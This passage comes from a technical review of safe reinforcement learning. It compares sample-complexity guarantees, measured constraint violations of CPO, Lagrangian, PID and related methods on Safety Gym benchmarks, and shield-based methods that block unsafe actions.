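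With high probability, every policy in the run is safe and the last one is close to optimal. To reach a reward accuracy of ε, the method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, so making ε ten times smaller multiplies the number of samples by about a million.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to human judgments and explains why high accuracy requires so many episodes. Reaching accuracy ε requires an η of about ε, so the margin may also shrink to about ε. Because the barrier's gradient divides by the margin, an error in the margin causes an error about 1/ε times as large in the gradient. The gradient must be accurate to about ε, so the margin must be accurate to about ε². That takes about 1/ε⁴ episodes per update, and training takes about 1/ε² updates.

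Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with a method that needs only 1/ε⁴ samples but guarantees zero violation only on average over the run. They attribute the extra factor of 1/ε² to the requirement that every policy be safe. Whether a better algorithm could avoid this factor is an open question.

The safety result requires a known safe starting policy, the escape direction near the limit, and bounds on the first and second derivatives of the logarithm of the action probabilities. Near-optimality also requires that the policy keep exploring and that the class of policies be rich enough to represent good behavior. Common softmax policies fail the exploration condition as they approach a deterministic policy, so Ni and Kamgarpour suggest restricting the parameters to a bounded region.

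### When only the returned policy is safe

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines safe exploration as requiring every intermediate policy to be safe, not only the final one. Many sample-complexity theorems don't guarantee this. In *Learning with Safety Constraints*, HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) count the samples an algorithm needs to return a policy that is within ε of the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most ε. They acknowledge that the constraints are violated during learning, and cite this as a reason to use as few samples as possible. One of their two algorithms samples every action in every state equally often, including the dangerous ones.

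*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs close to the theoretical minimum number of episodes for an agent that learns from its own episodes. If the returned policy may exceed the limit by ε, the algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, it needs on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay under the limit. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, ζ can't exceed 25, so the second count is at least 1,600 times the first.

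The policies run during training have a much weaker guarantee. The algorithm deliberately underestimates costs to encourage exploration, and for the exact version it compensates by tightening the limit slightly. The theorem then bounds only the signed sum of the violations over all episodes.

The returned policy is a mixture of all the training policies. It picks one at random for each episode, so its expected cost is the average of theirs. Like the cost rate, that average can meet the limit even if many of the policies exceed it, so a designer who deployed the mixture could still run an unsafe policy in many episodes.

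### What the counts mean for neural networks

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues include the constants in their bound, so we can work out an example. For a grid of 100 cells with four actions, episodes of 100 steps and one constraint, it takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ samples by their formula to return a policy within 0.2 of both targets with 95 percent confidence. By comparison, the Point robot's whole training run had 10⁷ steps.

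The log-barrier bound is far larger. With one constraint, it includes a factor of (1 − γ)⁻²², which is 10⁴⁴ at γ = 0.99. The proof allows for the worst case at every stage, so this upper limit doesn't show that a robot needs that much data. But a designer who wanted the guarantee would have to use such formulas to choose the batch size. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) presents a penalty method with the same 1/ε⁶ rate. It calls the sample count relatively large and describes the choice of step and batch sizes as an unsolved gap between theory and practice.

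No proof can reduce the required number of samples below a certain level. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives a lower bound for problems that limit the probability of a bad outcome. Any method that returns an exactly safe policy at least two-thirds of the time needs, in the worst case, a number of samples at least proportional to SA/((1 − γ)ρ²), where ρ is a safety margin that some policies have. This holds even if the method can sample any state and has no reward to maximize. The bound grows with the number of states, so a guarantee for continuous spaces has to assume something about how states resemble one another. The bound is much too small to show that 1/ε⁶ is necessary.

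One such assumption is that a known list of n features describes each state and action, and that the transition probabilities are linear in those features. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, use it to keep every policy safe with high probability, with an amount of computation that doesn't depend on the number of states. Their algorithm still needs a known safe policy to fall back on. The bound on how many episodes use that policy is of order n³H⁴/ξ², where H is the episode length and ξ is the policy's safety margin. For episodes of 1,000 steps and a margin of 12.5, the bound is more than six billion episodes even with a single feature, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem also requires the features in advance, whereas a neural network learns them during training.

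The log-barrier method doesn't need features, but it assumes bounds on derivatives that most deep networks don't satisfy. The gradient for one layer scales with the weights in the others, so no fixed bound holds unless the weights are restricted. Chen and colleagues tested their version on a language model with three billion parameters by freezing the model and training an eight-parameter adapter. They used other models' scores to simulate the human judgments. By their estimates, every policy in three runs stayed within the harmlessness limit, including the slightly altered policies used to estimate gradients. A Lagrangian-type method they compared it with became more helpful, but 43.5 percent of its policies broke the limit. Part of the bound on the number of human judgments grows with the fifth power of the number of trained parameters. That power is about 33,000 for eight parameters and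 10³⁰ for a million.

The theorem doesn't explain the absence of constraint violations even in their smaller test, which had six states. At the less noisy of the two settings, their formula gives an error margin of more than 1,000, while the starting policy's safety margins were at most 0.52. The lower confidence bound would be so far below zero that the algorithm couldn't have taken a valid first step, so the runs must have used much smaller error margins than the proof requires.

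*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to practical robot control with a method called SOOPER. It learns a model of the dynamics, estimates the model's uncertainty, and starts with a cautious policy, perhaps trained in a simulator. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, SOOPER switches to the cautious policy. For example, with a limit of 10 and a cost of 4 so far, it switches if the estimated future cost is 6 or more.

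They prove that, with high probability, the expected cost meets the limit in every episode, even with continuous states and actions. The proof requires known bounds on how sharply the dynamics and costs can change, and an uncertainty estimate that contains the true dynamics. The cautious policy must also be at least as safe, from every state, as the best policy that meets the limit.

In practice, SOOPER trains several neural networks and uses their disagreement as its measure of uncertainty. In five simulated tasks, its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training. On a real remote-controlled race car, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward without exceeding the limit. But the networks can all make the same wrong prediction, and their disagreement would then be low. Wendl and colleagues found the disagreement reliable in their experiments, but their theorem assumes calibrated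 uncertainty, which is a stronger condition.

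## Measured constraint violations and their causes

The proved bounds are too loose to predict how far a trained policy will exceed its cost limit, so this has to be measured in training runs. The early results conflict. In 2017, CPO kept costs close to their limits while a Lagrangian method often overshot. In 2019, a study co-written by CPO's first author found that, on a new set of tasks, Lagrangian methods ended close to the limit and CPO ended far above it.

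### Five tasks in 2017

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on five combinations of simulated robot and task. A point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid all performed the circle task, and the point mass and the ant also had to gather apples among bombs.

| Task | Training runs | Steps per episode | Cost limit | Episodes per update, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 5 | 770 |
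| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 10 | 200 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Point-Gather | 5 | 15 | 0.1 | 3,300 |
| Ant-Gather | 10 | 500 | 0.2 | 200 |

"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares CPO with primal-dual optimization, a Lagrangian method, using the same trust-region updates for both. It also tests TRPO without constraints. TRPO exceeded the limits, which confirmed that the robots could earn more reward by violating them.

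CPO's average cost followed the limit almost exactly on both point-mass tasks and approximately on the other three. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout it. Starting its penalty weight at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point mass within the limit but could reduce the reward substantially.

In four of the five tasks, however, the plotted cost is larger than the true cost because it includes cost shaping, the safety margin based on a network's predictions of danger. When a curve lies on the limit in these plots, the true cost was therefore below the limit by an unknown amount. Only the Point-Gather plot shows the true cost.

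The margin could be large even in Ant-Gather, where Achiam and colleagues multiplied the added term by 0.01. If the network estimated a 10 percent chance of danger at every step, the term would add about 0.18 to the discounted cost of a 500-step episode, nearly all of the 0.2 limit.

Achiam and colleagues also compared CPO's true costs when trained with and without cost shaping. Shaping made up for almost all of CPO's approximation errors, but CPO came close to meeting the limit even without it. They plot the comparison but give no numbers for the remaining excess.

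The curves are also averages over five or ten training runs. If half the runs have a cost of 8 at some update and the other half have a cost of 12, the average is 10, which could be exactly the limit. Because the averages don't show individual runs, they can't confirm the claim that every policy stays near its limit.

### Safety Gym reverses the ranking

Safety Gym has 18 environments with constraints, which combine three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. Besides Point, the robots are Car, which has two independently driven wheels, and the four-legged Doggo. The tasks are to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Depending on the task, the robots must also avoid hazards, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Level 2 environments contain more of these than level 1 environments.

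Ray and colleagues trained each method three times per environment. They trained Doggo for 100 million steps and updated its policy every 60,000 steps, so each Doggo run produced about 1,667 policies. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per episode. CPO ran without the danger predictor.

Each result was divided by that of PPO trained without a constraint so that results could be averaged over environments. A normalized violation of 1 means the final policy exceeded the limit by as much as PPO's did, and 0 means it met the limit. The normalized cost rate compares all unsafe steps during training, including those within the limit, with PPO's.

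| Method, all 18 environments | Return | Violation at the end | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

Suppose PPO averages 125 unsafe steps per episode in an environment where the limit is 25. A normalized violation of 0.593 then means about 84 unsafe steps per episode, and 0.018 means about 27. If PPO's average is the same throughout training, CPO's cost rate corresponds to about 81 unsafe steps per training episode and TRPO-Lagrangian's to about 33. Even TRPO-Lagrangian would therefore exceed the limit on average during training, although it ended close to it.

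Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, so CPO's higher return doesn't compensate for its violations. Compared with unconstrained TRPO, CPO reduced the violation by about half and the return by 28 percent, while TRPO-Lagrangian reduced the violation by 98 percent and the return by 70 percent.

The average over all environments hides large differences between robots.

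| Environments | CPO: return | CPO: violation | TRPO-Lagrangian: return | TRPO-Lagrangian: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.565 | 0.014 |
| Car | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.374 | 0.022 |
| Doggo | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| Level 1, all robots | 0.946 | 0.757 | 0.509 | 0.024 |
| Level 2, all robots | 0.621 | 0.428 | 0.153 | 0.013 |

No constrained method in the study made Doggo both safe and useful. CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did and earned about half the return. TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit, but mostly because it did little of the task, earning about 5 percent of PPO's return. PPO-Lagrangian's return was zero.

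Ray and colleagues concluded that approximation errors keep CPO from fully satisfying constraints on "virtually all of these environments" and acknowledged that their results contradict those from 2017.

### Possible reasons for the reversal

Ray and colleagues infer that their environments are harder than the ones on which CPO had succeeded. The results by robot support this, since CPO did worst with Doggo, which has to learn to walk. The results by level are harder to interpret because CPO's violation is divided by PPO's. The normalized violation is higher on the easier level (0.757 versus 0.428), but PPO exceeds the limit by less there, so CPO's actual excess could still be smaller. For example, if PPO exceeds the limit by 40 unsafe steps on the easier level and 150 on the harder one, CPO exceeds it by about 30 and 64.

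Something about the harder tasks must affect CPO more than TRPO-Lagrangian, because task difficulty alone can't explain the gap between them. Both methods used the same tasks and batch sizes, and both based their updates on TRPO.

One possible cause is noise in the data. A Safety Gym batch contains 30 episodes for Point and Car and 60 for Doggo, each with a new random layout. In the 2017 experiments, four of the five tasks had at least 200 episodes per batch. Noisier batches make every method's estimates worse, but a Lagrangian method, unlike CPO, has a way to correct a persistent error.

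Suppose the cost limit is 25 and each method underestimates the next policy's cost by 10 at every update. CPO selects a policy with a predicted cost of 25, but the true cost is 35. After the next batch measures the excess, CPO's update targets a reduction of 10. The same error cancels that reduction, and the cost can stay at 35 indefinitely. With a Lagrangian method, the penalty weight keeps growing while the measured cost is above the limit, and eventually becomes large enough to bring the true cost down. CPO computes its weights from scratch at every update, which avoids the lag of a Lagrangian method but also means that past violations don't accumulate in the weights.

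This mechanism requires errors mostly in one direction, because errors that were too high as often as too low would make CPO's cost fluctuate around the limit instead of staying above it.

The missing danger predictor probably explains only part of the reversal. With it, CPO would have aimed for a lower true cost in Safety Gym, leaving more room for error. But in the 2017 experiments, CPO kept even the enlarged cost near its limit, so its errors on those tasks must have been small. In Point-Gather, it kept the cost near the limit without a predictor. Achiam and colleagues also mention that the added term smooths out rare costs, which could make them easier to estimate. Ray and colleagues didn't run CPO with the predictor, so their results can't show how much it would have helped.

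Tuning could have favored either CPO or the Lagrangian methods. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues gave the Lagrangian method the same general settings as CPO, including one they had chosen by a search, and tried only two learning rates for its penalty weight. In 2019, Ray and colleagues tuned each type of algorithm by hand and warned that the results might not reflect any algorithm's best performance.

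Achiam's thesis discusses a similar problem in research on bonuses that encourage robots to explore. A later comparison with more equal tuning found that newer bonuses hadn't improved on an older one. Achiam speculates that most such differences come from tuning.

### From CPO to feedback control

Achiam writes that Safety Gym revealed the limits of CPO and inspired work in a different direction. The thesis then improves the Lagrangian method with ideas from control engineering, a field that has long dealt with systems that overshoot a target.

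The usual update of the penalty weight λ adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. It removes persistent errors but responds late, so the cost and the weight can keep oscillating. The thesis adds two terms:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the running total of excesses (never below zero), and ∂ is the recent rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. If there was no earlier excess and a policy's cost jumps from 25 to 60 against a limit of 25, all three quantities equal 35. With each constant at 0.01, the weight rises to 1.05 at once, compared with 0.35 from the integral term alone. When the cost returns to 25, the proportional and derivative terms drop to zero, so the penalty weakens quickly.

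Engineers call this combination PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative. Achiam reports that it damped the oscillations and made the method less sensitive to its settings. One of the main demonstrations uses Doggo with a limit of 200 unsafe steps per episode, eight times the 2019 benchmark's limit of 25, so it doesn't show that Doggo can learn to be useful at the lower limit.

Achiam argues in the thesis that if exceeding the limit would cause a disaster that must never happen, the oscillations during training rule out the ordinary Lagrangian method, however safe its final policy may be.

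### During training and at the end

A comparison by Milosevic and colleagues lets readers separate the two kinds of violation task by task. They tested C-TRPO, which builds a cost barrier into the trust region, against nine other methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Four tasks reward a robot for running but penalize it for going too fast, and the other four involve navigation. They trained each method five times on each task, for 10 million steps per run.

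Their main measure of safety during training is the cost regret. They add up the amounts by which the expected cost of each policy in a training run exceeds the limit, counting zero for policies within the limit. For example, a regret of 2,500 over 500 policies means an average excess of 5 unsafe steps per policy.

Each cell below gives the final policy's cost, followed by the cost regret. The benchmark's usual limit is 25.

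| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 25.1 / 1,324 | 18.8 / 244 | 20.8 / 2,774 | 26.2 / 1,417 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 23.1 / 1,142 | 20.0 / 105 | 25.0 / 2,547 | 26.5 / 2,094 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 16.2 / 117 | 12.2 / 186 | 22.0 / 1,110 | 20.3 / 914 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 25.7 / 3,568 | 20.4 / 1,056 | 13.7 / 6,076 | 18.6 / 3,650 |
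| Racecar, circle | 23.1 / 2,247 | 21.7 / 1,466 | 20.6 / 4,890 | 33.3 / 2,574 |
| Point, goal | 28.2 / 2,532 | 29.6 / 2,460 | 28.4 / 4,095 | 21.8 / 2,234 |
| Car, buttons | 33.5 / 6,067 | 36.8 / 6,300 | 24.4 / 10,343 | 23.8 / 3,256 |
| Point, push | 28.9 / 2,701 | 27.1 / 2,626 | 13.7 / 2,828 | 22.8 / 1,981 |

C-TRPO's regret was 70 to 91 percent lower than CPO's on three of the four speed-limit tasks, but within 4 percent of CPO's on three of the four navigation tasks. A likely reason is that a robot that hasn't yet learned to run can't break a speed limit, so training starts with a safe policy and the barrier can keep later policies safe. In the navigation tasks, an untrained robot that wanders among hazards may already exceed its limit. C-TRPO then takes recovery steps much like CPO's, and the barrier has no effect until the policy is safe.

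Like CPO, C-TRPO ended above the limit on three navigation tasks: the Point goal, Car and Point push tasks. Milosevic and colleagues nevertheless class C-TRPO as probably safe at the end of training and CPO as probably unsafe, because they judge by an average over all eight tasks. A simple average of the final costs in the table is 23.3 for C-TRPO, which is below the limit, and 25.5 for CPO, which is above it. With five runs per task, the final costs are also uncertain. For CPO on the Ant task, the confidence interval extends from about 8 to 36.

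More surprisingly, CPO had lower regret here than TRPO-Lagrangian on all eight tasks, although the difference on the Point push task was small. In Safety Gym, CPO's cost rate during training was 2.4 times that of TRPO-Lagrangian.

Part of the reason is that safe policies offset unsafe ones in the cost rate but not in the regret. With a cost limit of 25, a method that alternates between costs of 50 and 0 has a lower cost rate than one that always produces a cost of 30, but its average regret per policy is 12.5 instead of 5. Regret is therefore higher for methods that oscillate around the limit, as Lagrangian methods tend to do.

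CPO's final policies also came much closer to the limit than the 2019 results might suggest. The largest final excess in the table is 8.5 unsafe steps. The two studies used different tasks and scales, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they support the view that the task and the implementation account for much of CPO's poor record in Safety Gym.

The PID method, a form of feedback control that uses PPO, had lower regret than ordinary PPO-Lagrangian on all eight tasks. Its regret was lower than CPO's on three navigation tasks and higher on the other five tasks. The method also gave up reward for safety. It earned 6.1 on the Point goal task, compared with 20.4 for CPO, and its reward on the Car task was negative.

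PCPO, which uses projection, showed a similar trade-off. On the Ant task, its regret was 251, about the same as C-TRPO's, but its reward was only 1,710, compared with 3,099 for C-TRPO and 3,107 for CPO.

P3O penalizes violations within PPO and has neither a trust-region constraint on cost nor a CPO-type theorem, yet it had the best safety record during training, with the lowest regret on six of the eight tasks. Its regret was zero on the Humanoid task and 11 on the Ant task, where it earned slightly more reward than C-TRPO. It earned far less reward than CPO on the Point goal and Racecar tasks, and it was unreliable on the Car task, where its regret was 12,134, twice CPO's.

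### Errors in the cost estimates

While tuning their 2017 experiments, Achiam and colleagues isolated one cause of unsafe updates, the setting that controls how cost advantages mix observed costs with the value network's estimates. For the ant and the humanoid, a setting of 1 led to overestimated cost gradients, but 0.92 worked nearly as well as the 0.5 they chose. At 0.92, the estimate depends mainly on observed costs over about the next 12 steps and then on the value network, while at 1 it depends on about 200 steps. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from not relying on costs far in the future, and the exact setting matters less.

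Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found that value networks erred in the opposite direction. In the environments they tested, the networks consistently predicted too little future cost during training with CPO and with the PID Lagrangian method. They estimated the true values by averaging the costs of 1,000 episodes under the current policy.

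Their explanation starts with an algorithm that selects the lowest of several noisy cost estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 6. The lower of the two estimates is 4 three times out of four and 6 otherwise, so its average is 4.5. An algorithm that trains its network on these minimums will learn costs that are too low. Dangerous actions may then look safe, especially if their expected reward is high.

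The measurement is more convincing than the explanation, at least for CPO. The argument about minimums applies to Q-learning, where the network's training target contains the lowest cost estimate. Gao and colleagues extend it to algorithms that update the policy by following the gradient of the estimated cost. But CPO trains its value network on the costs the current policy incurs, without taking a minimum. The network could underestimate costs for other reasons, such as lagging behind a policy that is becoming more dangerous.

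An underestimate also does more harm when it is larger in dangerous states than in safe ones, because the robot then has too little reason to avoid the dangerous states. If the network's predictions are too low by 10 in every state, the error barely matters. The cost advantage compares the value of the next state with that of the current one, so most of the error cancels. The remainder is the same for every action, so the update still favors the same actions. An average error over many states can't distinguish these two cases.

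To correct the bias, Gao and colleagues developed MICE, which works with either CPO or the PID method. It stores recent unsafe states in a memory and adds an extra cost when the robot is in a similar state. A weighting factor adjusts this extra cost according to the estimated bias. Ray and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that memory might help, because an algorithm that discards its old data has to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn from them.

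Gao and colleagues trained MICE six times on each of eight simulated tasks and found fewer violations than existing methods produced, with similar reward. On the four running tasks with a speed limit, they report that MICE stayed within the limit of 25 throughout training. Its predictions of future cost also moved closer to the true values.

A further experiment replaced the extra cost in MICE with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Adding the same cost everywhere therefore doesn't reproduce the benefit of MICE, which depends on where the extra cost applies. This fits the point that a uniform error largely cancels.

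The results with MICE don't prove that underestimation caused the original violations, because MICE both corrects the predictions and adds a safety margin around states that have proved dangerous. The margin could reduce violations even if the original predictions were accurate. The danger predictor from 2017 added a similar margin, so the results are also indirect evidence that leaving out the predictor hurt CPO in Safety Gym. A direct test would compare MICE with that predictor on the same tasks.

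The two findings about bias are compatible because an overestimated gradient and an underestimated cost value can both lead CPO to accept a policy that is wrongly predicted to meet the limit.

Random errors can also cause violations. When Milosevic and colleagues added noise to C-TRPO's cost values, violations grew but the final reward fell only slightly, so someone tracking only the reward would hardly have noticed the problem.

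### When to stop recovering

CPO stops taking recovery steps as soon as an ordinary update appears possible, often while the policy is still close to the limit. A small error can then push the policy over the limit again.

When C-TRPO recovers from a constraint violation, it continues until the cost falls to 80 percent of the limit. Milosevic and colleagues tested this rule separately from C-TRPO's barrier by running both CPO and C-TRPO with and without the rule. The rule made both methods safer and slightly reduced C-TRPO's reward. But C-TRPO without the rule still had lower regret than CPO with it, so the barrier accounts for much of the improvement.

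This experiment suggests that some of CPO's violations come from repeatedly returning to the edge of the safe set. Results with a cost limit of zero also support this. Most updates are then recovery steps, and Wagner and colleagues report that CPO often achieves a low cost but earns little reward. CPO can evidently lower the cost when it does nothing else, but keeping the cost down is harder when the next update also has to raise the reward.

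Wagner and colleagues report that SB-TRPO, which has no separate recovery step, achieves strong task performance and high safety on Safety Gymnasium tasks. They evaluate only the final policy, so their results address CPO's low reward at a limit of zero but don't show how safe the successive policies are.

### What average costs hide

Most of these results are averages over episodes, and they also leave out the order of events within an episode. A robot that touches a hazard for one step on 25 separate occasions has the same cost as one that stays in a hazard for 25 steps in a row. If the hazard were a motor overload, and the motor could survive short overloads but not a long one, only the second robot's motor would burn out.

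*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* proposes a measure for this difference, the expected maximum number of consecutive unsafe steps. It is the length of the longest run of unsafe steps in each episode, averaged over episodes. The robot with brief contacts would score 1 and the other robot 25. The measure is useful when harm builds up over time, but an episode with a single fatal collision would score only 1, the lowest possible score above zero.

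Averages over training runs can also hide bad runs. To summarize all eight tasks, Milosevic and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results before averaging. This keeps a few extreme runs from distorting a comparison between algorithms. But with 40 runs per method, it also drops the 10 with the highest final cost, which a safety engineer would most want to examine. They do report each task separately, which reveals the violations on the navigation tasks.

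A report on safety during training would ideally include the cost of every policy in every run, the share of policies over the limit and the largest excess. The 2017 claim is about each update, so a final cost or a cost rate can't test it. Cost regret is a better test because policies under the limit can't offset those over it. But a regret of 1,000 could come from 500 policies that each exceed the limit by 2, or from one policy that spends all its time in hazards and a few others that slightly exceed the limit.

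All of these experiments with CPO and its successors ran in simulators, where a violation is recorded but doesn't damage the robot. Wendl and colleagues trained a physical race car, but their method relies on a learned model and a cautious fallback policy, so its success isn't evidence for CPO's updates. In his thesis, Achiam describes Safety Gym's hazards as crude representations of those in robotics. He considers the benchmark useful for testing whether a learning method is well designed, but not for deciding whether a system is safe enough to use in the real world.

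## What shields guarantee at each step and what they assume

A shield checks each action before the robot takes it, whereas CPO and the methods that followed it can only make an unsafe action less likely after the next update. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gave the standard way to build a shield. The guarantee covers every step of training, but it requires the designer to know beforehand what the environment might do.

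### A rule, a model and a game

The designer starts with a safety rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. For a hot-water tank, the rule might be that the level always stays between 0 and 100 liters and that the valve keeps its setting for three seconds after it opens or closes. A safety rule forbids something bad, and any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The robot eventually reaches its goal" is not a safety rule, so a shield of this kind can't enforce it.

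A program translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of as much of the past as the rule requires. For example, if a robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, the automaton has to count those steps.

The designer also supplies an abstraction, a finite model of what could happen after each action. In the tank, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and 0 to 1 liter flows out. The model needs no probabilities, and it can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the heater's energy use. But it must include everything the real tank might do that does affect safety.

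The rule and the model together define a game. In each round, the environment makes any move the model allows, and then the robot picks an action. The robot loses if it ever breaks the rule. The winning region is the set of states from which the robot can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does. To find this region, a program starts with every state that doesn't break the rule, removes any state where no action is sure to lead to a remaining state, and repeats the removal until nothing changes.

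The shield then allows an action only if it keeps the game in the winning region. In the tank example, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters, because an open valve has to stay open for three seconds, and at 2 liters per second a level of 94 would reach 100.

A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) still builds its shields from the same kind of game.

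### A trap in a small grid

Suppose a robot moves north, south, east or west in a grid of eight cells, T1 to T4 in the top row and B1 to B4 in the bottom row. If it drives into the outer wall, it stays where it is. On the conveyor belt, it moves one cell east whatever it tries to do. It must never enter the hazard.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | floor | belt | belt | hazard |
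| **B** | floor | floor | floor | floor |

The elimination starts with the seven cells outside the hazard. Every action in T3 leads to the hazard, so T3 drops out. Every action in T2 leads to T3, so T2 drops out too. From each of the other five cells, the robot has an action that keeps it among those five, so they form the winning region.

The shield blocks four moves: north from B2, B3 and B4, and east from T1. Only the move north from B4 enters the hazard immediately. Moving east from T1 puts the robot on T2, which isn't a hazard, but no action from there can stop the belt from carrying it into the hazard two steps later. A filter that checked only two steps ahead would allow this move.

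### The exact guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no step breaks the rule if the run starts in the winning region and the environment behaves only in ways the model allows. This holds from the first training step and for any learner, including one that picks its actions at random.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts in the winning region. From every state in that region, at least one action keeps the robot inside it whatever the environment does next, and the shield allows only those actions. The robot therefore never leaves the region and always has an allowed action. This result holds for every run, not just on average, and it leaves no margin for violations.

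They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, the action would have some chance of leading to a violation whatever the robot did afterward.

The starting state must be inside the winning region, and *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls it "hopeless" to ensure safety from outside it. A shield that replaces the learner's choices must also stay in place after training. One scheme credits the learner's unsafe choice with the reward from the replacement action, so the learner never learns to avoid that choice.

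In one test, a simulated car had to learn to drive around a block without hitting the walls. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

### Allowing a small probability of harm

The classic shield assumes that any event that can happen will happen at the worst moment. Suppose the belt is faulty and runs at random on only 10 percent of steps, and the robot can walk off whenever it isn't running. The shield still blocks T2, because the belt could run twice in a row. But if the robot always tries to step off southward, its chance of reaching the hazard is only 10 percent from T3 and 1 percent from T2.

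Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield that uses such probabilities. The designer sets p, the largest acceptable probability of reaching an unsafe state during an episode. For each state, a program computes an upper bound on the lowest risk the robot could achieve from there. Ordinary value iteration, the usual method for such problems, approaches this risk from below, so stopping it early could make a state look safer than it is. The program therefore uses a version that also gives an upper bound.

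The robot then keeps track of a safety level, which starts at p and represents the risk it may still take. With each action, it assigns a level to every possible next state. The average of these levels can't exceed the current level, and each state's level must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state.

With p = 0.05, the robot can step onto T2 and then try to leave for B2. It has a 10 percent chance of ending up in T3, for which it must reserve a level of 0.1, and this uses 0.01 of the 0.05. The other 0.04 goes to B2, which the robot reaches with probability 0.9, so its level there is about 0.044. If the belt never catches it, the robot can make six crossings in total before its level is too low for another.

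The shield keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state at or below p in every episode, both during and after training. No such shield exists if the lowest achievable risk at the start is above p. If p is 0.01, the guarantee would allow about 100 unsafe episodes in a training run of 10,000.

This guarantee applies to finite problems, and the designer must know the probability of every event that affects safety, whereas the classic shield needs only a list of possible events. If the belt actually ran on 20 percent of steps, the same plan of up to six crossings would have a total risk of about 15 percent, three times the limit. The safety model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. In a test on a version of Pac-Man, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues left out the coins, and the safety model still had more than 100,000 states.

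### Learning the model during training

A designer who doesn't know the dynamics can try to learn them. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to predict what happens next in Atari games. They assumed only that someone had labeled which game states were unsafe.

Before each action, the shield uses the learned model to simulate 512 possible futures of 15 steps each, and another network estimates the danger beyond that. The shield accepts the action if at least 99 percent of the futures appear safe for the next 30 steps, which allows up to five violations. Otherwise, a backup policy trained to minimize cost takes over.

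This test is meant to ensure that the true risk over the next 30 steps is at most 10 percent. Nine of those percentage points are a margin ε for estimation error. Their theorem justifies the margin if, in every state, the model's probabilities for the next state are off by a total of at most ε/n, where n is the number of steps the shield looks ahead. For 30 steps, this limit is 0.003. By their formula, 512 simulations give only about 75 percent confidence in each estimate, and 95 percent confidence would require 911 simulations.

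Even with a perfect model, a policy could meet the requirement and still violate the rule often. A steady risk of 0.35 percent per step gives a 10 percent risk over 30 steps, which meets the requirement but would lead to about 35,000 violations in 10 million steps. In Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments, with one 10-million-step training run per game, the number of violations ranged from 10,936 in Kung-Fu Master to 132,147 in Enduro. Without a shield, the same learner had 427,476 violations in Kung-Fu Master and 167,933 in Enduro.

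Some of these violations probably happened before the networks had learned enough to help. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their method has few guarantees early in training, because it learns every component from scratch. The fixed look-ahead can also miss traps. In their example, a robot that can see two cells ahead can't detect that a conveyor belt leads to a vat of acid. The network that estimates later danger is meant to extend the robot's view, but the guarantee then also depends on that network's accuracy.

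### A budget for expected cost

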